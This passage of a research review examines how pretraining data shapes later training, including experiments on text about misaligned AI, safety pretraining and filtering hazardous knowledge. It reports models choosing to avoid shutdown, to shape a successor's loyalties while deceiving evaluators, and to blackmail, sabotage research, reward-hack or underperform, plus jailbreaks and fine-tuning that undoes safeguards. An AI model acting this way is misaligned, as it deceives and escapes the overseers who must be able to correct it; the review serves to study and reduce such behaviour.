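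With so many attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses almost never pass all the tests. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, although this check used only two problems.

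The limit that Yue and colleagues observed applies to models learning from their own attempts, and their results do not support extending it to all post-training. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model however many attempts the models were given. This method, called distillation, supplies solutions that the smaller model might never have written.

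Later work has found similar patterns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models already backtrack and check their work, and that starting Qwen3's response with a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

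*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the crossover in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The fall is weak evidence by itself, because on a test of 30 problems it would amount to only one problem.

### When reinforcement learning extends what a model can do

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, cite ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that longer training can change it. ProRL improved performance on synthetic reasoning tasks where the base models were weak. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* gives a more modest estimate. Short training mainly improved formatting, and sustained training added a gain in reasoning that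 was much smaller than the formatting gain.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the results conflict because nobody knows what the base models learned in pretraining. They therefore trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems that required a chain of arithmetic steps. The pretraining problems had two to ten steps, and a solution counted only if every step was correct.

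Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the shorter problems but never pass@128, which was already near its maximum. On longer problems it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, but only when the training problems had 11 to 14 steps. The base model could sometimes solve problems of that length, so training had some successes to reinforce. Yue and colleagues' benchmarks may resemble the shorter problems, because web text already covers mathematics and code well.

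A second experiment varied the pretraining data and kept reinforcement learning the same. The base models saw problems of up to 20 steps set in one kind of story, plus a varying share of two-step problems set in another. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds of story equally, with problems of up to 20 steps. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. With 1%, they learned to solve even its 20-step problems. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore clearly depended on the pretraining data, though the models were tiny and had seen only arithmetic.

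Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. Reinforcement learning raised GSM8K pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% for a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Some runs on the early copies failed, depending on the random seed, and these results exclude them. The pretraining mixture was about 20% mathematics, far more than ordinary web text contains.

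Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a base model. When applied after SFT on solutions to the same problems, it still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the preceding SFT, not reinforcement learning itself, causes this narrowing.

That explanation does not fit Yue and colleagues' maths results, because they also used models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The results may disagree because 32 attempts are too few for the base model to catch up. They may also disagree because the Qwen models had been through midtraining on data similar to post-training data, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a common explanation for why Qwen responds so well to reinforcement learning. If midtraining is the reason, then what counts as a "base" model affects whether later training appears to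 add abilities.

Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on harder competition problems, so Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with four times as many parameters started from a higher score but did not gain more from reinforcement learning than the original model. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the original model's pretraining substantially increased the gain.

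If the base model matters this much, it should be possible to predict the gain from reinforcement learning in advance. Qu proposes measuring how often the model already produces a complete solution and whether it can perform each step separately. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning should make them more frequent. If it can only perform the steps separately, it first has to learn to combine them. If it can't perform one of the steps, it needs other training before reinforcement learning.

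In Qu's test on strings of digits, operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B after different kinds of supervised training.

| Supervised training | Accuracy on F / G alone | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100% / 0% | 0% | 0% |
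| F, then 300 combined problems | 97% / 0% | 3% | 38% |
| F and G | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined problems | 100% / 100% | 18% | 48% |
| F and G, then 300 combined problems | 100% / 100% | 89% | 100% |

A model's ability to solve complete problems before reinforcement learning was a good predictor of whether it would improve. Across three models and six kinds of supervised training, all nine versions that solved any test problem beforehand improved, and eight of the nine that solved none stayed at zero. Performance on separate skills was a much worse predictor. The model that performed skills F and G perfectly learned nothing from reinforcement learning, while the one that failed every test of G by itself improved, apparently because it could use G inside a longer solution. Qu acknowledges that measuring separate skills has not yet been shown to improve the predictions.

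### Style, knowledge, reasoning and values

The hypothesis is best supported on style, which a prompt can supply, but even there its claim that changes are shallow describes common training methods better than what training could do. The evidence on knowledge is more mixed. Lin and colleagues found that base and aligned models agreed on most factual words, but this does not mean that later training cannot teach facts. Raghavendra and colleagues introduced models to 100 news events from after the base model's data ended. A model that had first practised multi-step questions learned and used the new facts better than the base model did. Later training can also weaken existing abilities. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, SFT on maths solutions lowered scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

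Whether later training adds reasoning abilities depends on the problem and on where the solutions come from. Reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already reach, but it can also combine skills into solutions that the base model almost never produced. Distillation can bring in solutions from another model. Later training can also change more than the output. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training altered weights in early layers and affected the quality of a model's judgements about a text, although the model's representation of the text remained largely intact.

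Values have been tested the least. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not use the word "aligned" for their own results, to prevent confusion with AI safety, and the reinforcement learning studies reward only correct answers. The safety studies mostly measure refusals, which depend on both recognising a sensitive request and being disposed to decline it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) separates the two in a study of political censorship. One model, Yi, had internal representations that distinguished political content but did not censor its answers. In the models that did censor, post-training seems to have connected recognition to refusal without removing the underlying knowledge.

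A base model can therefore contain what it needs to recognise a harmful request without being inclined to refuse it. Testing whether pretraining also affects that inclination calls for an experiment like the one Zhang and colleagues ran on arithmetic. Researchers would vary what the pretraining text contains about conduct, then give every model the same alignment training.

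## Experiments that change what pretraining text says about AI

The web contains many texts about AI, from science fiction with AI villains to research papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that such texts make models behave worse, because a model trained on many descriptions of treacherous AI predicts treachery when it writes as an AI. The persona selection model gives a reason to expect this, since it treats descriptions of AI as evidence about the assistant's character. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis by pretraining models on text that differed mainly in its content about AI, then giving every model the same post-training.

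### Four training texts and 4,174 dilemmas

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. There were four versions:

- The ordinary model trained on the text as it was.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most writing about AI, which came to 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. Repeats of other documents filled the gap.
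- The misaligned-text model also received synthetic documents in which an AI faces a choice and does the wrong thing. These made up about 1% of its tokens.
- The aligned-text model received a similar amount of text in which the AI does the right thing, often after considering the alternative.

The filter was deliberately crude. It dropped any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "transformer", and any document that mentioned an AI or a robot along with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". This also removed plenty of neutral and technical writing, so the filtered model's training data lacked more than gloomy stories.

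The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from AI safety literature. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, and the misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown. In one question, which draws on *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of rapid AI progress, the model is designing its successor and has found techniques that could shape the successor's loyalties. The aligned choice is to make the successor adopt the developers' goals, although the model's own preferences may then disappear. The misaligned choice is to make the successor loyal to the model's values while ensuring that evaluators see a system that follows the official specification. The researchers asked every question in four wordings, with the options in both orders, and averaged the results.

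Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, podcasts and *AI 2027*. Language models used these questions to write the added documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question, including news reports, research papers and film summaries. The aligned-text model had therefore trained on thousands of variations of each of these dilemmas, all with the right answer. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents from them. These held-out questions are a better test of a general effect, although they have the same format and cover similar dangers.

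### Results before and after post-training

Post-training followed the Olmo 3 recipe without its reinforcement learning. It consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of responses. Both datasets included some safety examples. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The prompt for the post-trained models included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

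| Model | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned text added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned text added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The benefit of the aligned documents is large, extends to the held-out questions and persists through post-training. The evidence that misaligned documents do harm is weaker. The rates of 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% that a model with no preference would score, and the added documents made no difference on the textbook questions. Filtering had a clearer effect, but the filter removed so much other text that the depiction of AI may not be the only cause.

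In these results, the effect of post-training also depended on the pretraining text. On the article questions, the same post-training lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 30 percentage points for the misaligned-text model, 11 for the ordinary model and 3 for the filtered model, and left the aligned-text model's rate unchanged. The effect also differed when measured in odds. Post-training cut the odds of a misaligned choice to about a quarter of their previous value for the misaligned-text model and to about three fifths for the ordinary model.

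When the prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant, which was closer to the base models' prompt, post-training roughly halved the misaligned-text model's rate, to 27%, but raised the aligned-text model's from 9% to 12%. Tice and colleagues attribute such increases to a mismatch in subject matter. Their added documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with users' requests for toxic or dangerous material.

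The model trained on stories of misaligned AI unexpectedly ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But this model's misalignment rate had already dropped substantially early in midtraining, while it was still receiving misaligned documents in the same proportion, and they have no explanation for the drop. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so they trained only one of each. Their error bars cover differences between prompts, not between training runs, so some of the odd results could be due to chance.

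The ordinary model is also a weak baseline. With the same prompt, the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action on 8% and 13% of the article questions, although their developers had added none of these documents. Both are much more capable, solving 79% and 86% of GSM8K's maths problems, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. So better training without these documents can apparently close most of the gap between 34% and 9%. The experiment does not show how much the documents would add to a stronger model.

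### Early and late documents

Tice and colleagues also trained models that received the documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. These models received about 500 million tokens of documents, roughly a tenth as many as the models above. The table shows how often they made misaligned choices on the article questions. The ordinary model did so 45% of the time before post-training and 34% after.

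| When the documents appeared | Aligned text, base | Aligned text, post-trained | Misaligned text, base | Misaligned text, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| Final billion tokens only | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

Inserting aligned documents late in training worked about as well as inserting them throughout. Developers can therefore try different documents on an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

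The study's best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment comes from adding misaligned documents late in pretraining. These documents raised the base models' misalignment rates well above 50%, including on the textbook questions, and after post-training the models were worse than the ordinary one. The same kind of text therefore improved the final model when it was spread throughout pretraining but harmed it when it was added at the end.

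A later experiment found a larger advantage for starting early. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person moral reflections into about 10% of documents, either from the beginning of pretraining or only at the end. In a model with 3 billion parameters, early insertion scored 19 percentage points better on a measure of risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. In a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text, the difference was about 4 points. Late insertion worked at least as well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The two studies' results on timing may differ because the reflections demonstrate how an assistant should think, while Tice and colleagues' documents describe what AI systems do.

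### What the documents did not change

The aligned documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the aligned-text model trained on the financial advice recommended "absolute censorship".

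*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure for misalignment that arises from reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Its researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents describing a world where people had come to see reward hacking by AI as helpful for alignment. They reasoned that a model that regarded the cheating as acceptable would have less reason to become bad in general, but the documents did not prevent the misalignment.

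Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python exercises did not undo the benefit of the aligned documents. The models generally kept the rates they had reached in post-training, whereas Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity would predict a drift back towards the base model. The aligned-text model is a poor test of this prediction because its rates before and after post-training were so close, but the ordinary model did not drift back either.

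The documents' effect was also fairly narrow. They barely changed the base models' scores on the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. In one variant, the midtraining data included classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion. These novels helped far less than documents about the dilemmas in the test. Tice and colleagues think the main reason may be that those documents resembled the test questions. If so, the effect should shrink as the tests become less like the documents.

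### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) examined this on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers made three versions of the model. One trained on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, one on the same amount of their misaligned documents, and one on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

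On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the version trained on aligned documents did best of the three and the version trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three versions chose the aligned action far more often than Tice and colleagues' models did.

This order did not hold on OpenAI's seven chat tests, which included one for deception in continuations of real ChatGPT conversations and one that gave the model a strong incentive to blackmail someone. The two versions trained on documents scored similarly on five of the tests. The version trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on every test as the version trained without the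 documents.

Tests of the models as agents, which act through tools over many steps, showed no consistent pattern. Some tests gave the model a chance to break rules secretly or to underperform on purpose. Others set programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The version trained on the aligned documents scored best on a test about falsifying logs and worst on one about checking long documents. The versions' average scores across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

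OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may have made alignment a more prominent subject for the model, which would help it learn good behaviour from later training. That would explain why even the misaligned documents seemed to help in chat. But OpenAI did not train a version on 340 million tokens of unrelated text, so extra training of any kind might have had the same effect. The models may also have become better at recognising tests, which OpenAI did not check.

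The two studies differ in almost every respect except the documents:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pretraining from scratch, plus late insertion | A finished pretrained model |
| Amount of added text | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million for late insertion | 340 million tokens |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
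| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |
| Tests | Two-choice questions | Two-choice questions, chats and agent tasks |

Tice and colleagues' design can show that text about AI causes a difference in models' multiple-choice answers and that the difference survives one common kind of post-training, but not whether a model that picks the right answer would also do the right thing with access to a company's email. OpenAI's design can test for this kind of generalisation because it gave the same models both near and distant tests. It found no effect in the distant tests, which is good evidence that the documents added late in training did not generalise. We can infer little from this about documents that run through all of pretraining, or about how documents combine with safety training. The differences on the original questions also shrank, but the design cannot identify why, since model size,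 reinforcement learning and the reasoning before each answer all changed at once.

### Later experiments

Most related experiments since March 2026 have trained existing models on additional documents, which takes much less compute than pretraining new ones. They test the same idea under different conditions, so they are not full replications.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic found a benefit. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, then on ordinary chat transcripts. The stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in agent scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, although the stories were not about such situations. With a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to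 19%.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results could differ because of the documents they used. Anthropic's stories followed a detailed account of how its model should behave, and many of the later ones described the character's reasons and inner life, while OpenAI reused text built around two-choice dilemmas. The base models, chat data and agent tests also differed, so neither result refutes the other.

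Studies also disagree about how long such effects last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 to 3,000 documents associating helpful AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favoured the documents because they supplied about 5.1 million tokens of training, while the questions and answers supplied 0.19 million. The difference in scores disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The effect Tice and colleagues found survived training on more than two million conversations, perhaps because they had added at least a hundred times as much text.

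Reinforcement learning seems to weaken these effects more than SFT does. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* trained models on documents about an invented world where AI clerks assign trading crews by an egalitarian charter rather than by price. It then fine-tuned them on cases where the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, one such model followed the charter 90% of the time, but replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured price reduced this to 13%. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points when SFT came next, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning without written reasoning came next.

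Text about the people who use AI can also change how a model behaves. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on matched sets of documents about these users. In one set, users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. The copy trained on exploitative users became less trusting and scored lower on tests of alignment. In a game where players could return some of the money they received, it sent an average of \$0.08 to a person with an exploitative record and \$7.19 to a random device with the same record. Training on text about misaligned AI, like that used by Tice and colleagues, produced a different pattern, so the result was not just a general response to negative writing. Kumar and colleagues started from a model that had already been through post-training and did not align it again afterwards, so they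 did not test whether such attitudes persist.

### Whether pretraining is a minority influence

Some readers of *AI 2027* objected that publishing such a scenario could help bring it about. In reply, the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before these experiments, argues that pretraining is only "a minority influence" on a model's alignment. Its main example is Claude 4, which mostly behaved like the helpful, honest assistant Anthropic had trained it to be, not like the Terminator. Claude also seemed to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, which is not typical of web text. When it misbehaved, for instance by flattering users, it was usually because of something post-training had rewarded.

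The AI Futures Project expected post-training to matter even more in future, as developers spent more computation on reinforcement learning. Training a model to solve hard problems could teach it to pursue success and treat rules as obstacles, however its pretraining text described robots. The group also cited an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which training on documents that described Claude as a frequent reward hacker made the model more likely to cheat, though even simple post-training removed most of that effect.

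OpenAI's results and the charter experiment support this view, since later training largely determined how those models behaved. Tice and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with it. Their post-training included 150,000 safety examples in SFT alone, yet a model that had received misaligned documents late still chose badly 43% of the time, compared with 9% for one that had received aligned documents. These results also count against judging a stage's influence by its share of computation, an assumption that the AI Futures Project itself presented as only an intuition. The final billion tokens were about 0.2% of a base model's training, but they changed its rate of bad choices from 45% to either 1% or 74%.

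A better reply is that post-training may determine most behaviour in the situations it covers, while pretraining still determines behaviour elsewhere. Claude 4 also provides an example for this side. Models from that family, whose safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, sometimes resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues think the models were falling back on expectations about AI learned from pretraining text, including science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The benefit of the added stories fits it too, though the stories could have helped even if pretraining text was not the original cause.

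These experiments do not show that one more scenario on the web does any harm. It took millions or billions of tokens to produce the effects, and researchers generated this text for the purpose and often placed it near the end of training. The AI Futures Project had also argued that, if self-fulfilling misalignment were real, developers could exploit it by training on a million stories of AI systems behaving well, and Tice and colleagues generated about 7.5 million such documents.

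## Experiments that add safety and values material before fine-tuning

Besides adding stories about AI, researchers have labelled, rewritten or removed harmful text before fine-tuning, and added documents that explain the values a model should hold. In several of these experiments, every model then went through the same fine-tuning, so the results show whether the earlier material changed the effect of fine-tuning.

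### Labelling good and bad text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues made an early attempt to build human preferences into pretraining. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate aims: to avoid offensive language, to avoid revealing personal information, and to write Python code that follows the standard style guide. For each aim, an automatic scorer rated the training text sentence by sentence or line by line.

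Their most successful method, conditional training, puts a marker before each sentence: "good" if its score passes a threshold, and "bad" if not. The model learns to predict markers and sentences together:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(c_i, x_i \mid c_{<i}, x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is a sentence and $c_i$ is its marker. To generate text, the user's program supplies the "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of sentence that followed this marker in training. The model still learns from insults, but it learns them as examples of bad text. This cut the average toxicity of its writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic. Discarding low-scoring documents also worked well, but for personal information and Python it cost more general ability.

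Conditional training uses the ordinary pretraining loss and introduces the preference only through the markers. It therefore keeps the method of pretraining but serves one of the purposes of alignment. Google later used similar markers for toxicity in part of PaLM 2's pretraining text.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether markers work as well when introduced after a period of ordinary pretraining. On the measure of leaked personal information, where lower is better, models scored 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half, and about 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth. Models that started earlier did better, but they also saw more markers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

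### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and had a language model rewrite the harmful ones. Pages scored 1 to 3 became educational text. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. Pages scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker politely refuses another's harmful request. The team then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

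The team also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. When the model writes, a sampling method called SafeBeam considers several possible continuations, drops the half most likely to lead to the tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

All the models had 1.7 billion parameters and went through nearly the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. After that tuning, few harmful requests succeeded with any of the models. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K's school maths problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

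| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags and SafeBeam also added | 8.4% |

The same refusal training produced similar behaviour in all the models after instruction tuning, but that behaviour lasted much better in some than in others. Someone who tested them only at that stage would have concluded that the pretraining text hardly mattered.

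Because each row adds to the one before, the table doesn't show the effect of the moral lessons alone. The last row also depends on a different sampling method. Still, the tags had to be in the pretraining text to have their full effect, since introducing them only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%.

The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% is evidence that filtering may make a model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest this happens because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

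### Removing hazardous knowledge

The case for filtering is stronger when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and fine-tune it to undo its safety training. For this reason, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and tested how long the model stayed ignorant under attack. The work came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

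The team started with a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The rest were flagged, and a small classifier could then identify the harmless ones so they could be kept. For pretraining, however, the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so it dropped all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the total. In one version, it used the classifier to keep more of the midtraining data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

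The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Those trained on filtered data did poorly on a test of knowledge related to biological threats, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted relearning the filtered material during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about it. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best post-training safeguards could withstand. The result agrees with the smaller GRAM experiments, in which filtering also outlasted unlearning.

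The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. None of the defences withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

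A model usually can't reveal a fact it never learned, but it doesn't need rare knowledge to be rude, and it may need to recognise rudeness to avoid it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether some toxic pretraining text helps with this. They trained models with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts.

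The table shows the average toxicity of the models' responses to one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering means shifting the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
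| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model pretrained with toxic text started out worse than the clean model but ended up better after every treatment. DPO lowered its score by 22 points, compared with 2.5 for the clean model. Because their ranking reversed, the interaction between pretraining data and treatment holds on any scale. However, the gain from SFT was small, and strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

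The proposed explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Suppose, to take an invented case, that the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical descriptions of the body. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units away from medical description. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect would be a quarter as large, and developers could steer harder before doing the same damage.

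Li and colleagues suspected that a concept gets a more distinct direction when it appears more often in training. They trained a tiny transformer with four dimensions on sequences that required twelve directions. Rare sequences had highly entangled directions, which became less entangled as the researchers added more of those sequences to the data. In the larger models, simple classifiers that read the internal activations detected toxic text slightly better when pretraining had included 4chan.

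This account fits steering best, because steering moves activations along such a direction. Whether it explains the DPO result is less clear, since DPO changes the model's weights. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% toxic text and rose beyond that, although it stayed below the clean model's level.

The benefit may not extend to deliberate attacks. An automated search for prompts that defeat safety measures succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests with the clean model under strong steering, and on 38.5% with the other model. This difference could be due to chance.

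Removing unwanted text sometimes backfires, but in Tice and colleagues' experiments, filtering out writing about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices both before and after post-training. Whether filtering helps probably depends on whether the model needs the removed text to recognise what it should avoid.

### When to introduce the material

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, repeated much of the *Safety Pretraining* experiment with different starting points. Their models trained only on safe text at first. The rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags arrived at the very beginning, after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, or never. The best starting point depended on how the researchers sampled from the finished model:

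| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | About 20% | 0% |
| Automated search for attacks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam relies on the model predicting the warning tag accurately, and more practice with the tag should improve those predictions. Sam and colleagues support this with their finding that an earlier start made it easier to distinguish safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations. For ordinary sampling, they suggest, but did not test, that a model learns safety material more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language. However, SafeBeam's results under attack don't fit the simple rule that an earlier start improves steering.

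Models that started training on safety material later also saw less of it. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity alone can't explain the results, because more material did not consistently make a model safer. But quantity could still explain them if there is an ideal amount, as there was for toxic text. A clean test of timing would give all models the same amount of safety material and change only when they see it.

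Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, came close to this with tiny networks and artificial languages. One language described people and had rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". Sentences that broke a rule counted as misaligned, a much simpler notion than misalignment in an AI assistant. Some networks saw 40% misaligned sentences throughout pretraining. For others, the share rose steadily from 5% to 80%, so they saw about as many misaligned sentences in total, but mostly late in pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned all the networks on sentences that followed the rules.

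When the networks wrote freely, almost none of their sentences broke a rule, regardless of training order. But when a prompt named Bob and stopped just before his job, networks that had trained on a steady mixture were more likely to give him the wrong job. As in *Safety Pretraining*, the networks seemed to behave similarly after fine-tuning, but a harder test revealed a difference left over from pretraining.

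A simpler experiment suggests why. Networks learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, and the researchers then trained them to refuse one of the two tasks. Networks that had learned both tasks in equal proportions from the start often refused the other task too. Those that had mostly practised one task at first rarely did. To look inside them, the researchers disabled the attention step in the second layer:

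| Pretraining order | Accuracy at copying first symbol | Accuracy at copying last symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture throughout | 52% | 43% |
| Mostly last-symbol copying at first | 2% | 99% |

Both tasks depended on the same component when the model was trained on an equal mixture, so training it to refuse one task interfered with the other. If training started with an uneven mixture, the model could still copy the last symbol without that component. This resembles the entanglement explanation for toxic text, except that the separation here depends on the order of the data rather than the amount.

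The results on rules seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, whose misaligned documents did lasting harm when they came late but not when they appeared throughout pretraining. However, that study used only about a tenth as many documents in the late case, so timing was not the only difference. Bob's job is also a very different subject from an AI system's loyalties, and neither result gives developers a general rule for where to put bad data.

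### Earlier bad data and later misalignment

More bad data in pretraining can also change the effect of later bad fine-tuning. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using small models and artificial tasks that each had two coherent answers. In one task, the "aligned" answer was the last item in a sequence and the "misaligned" answer was the first. The labels were arbitrary, since neither answer was better or more harmful.

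The researchers varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. They trained every model to give aligned answers on all the tasks, then to give misaligned answers on one task in one subject area. They then measured how far the misaligned answers spread to the same task in other areas.

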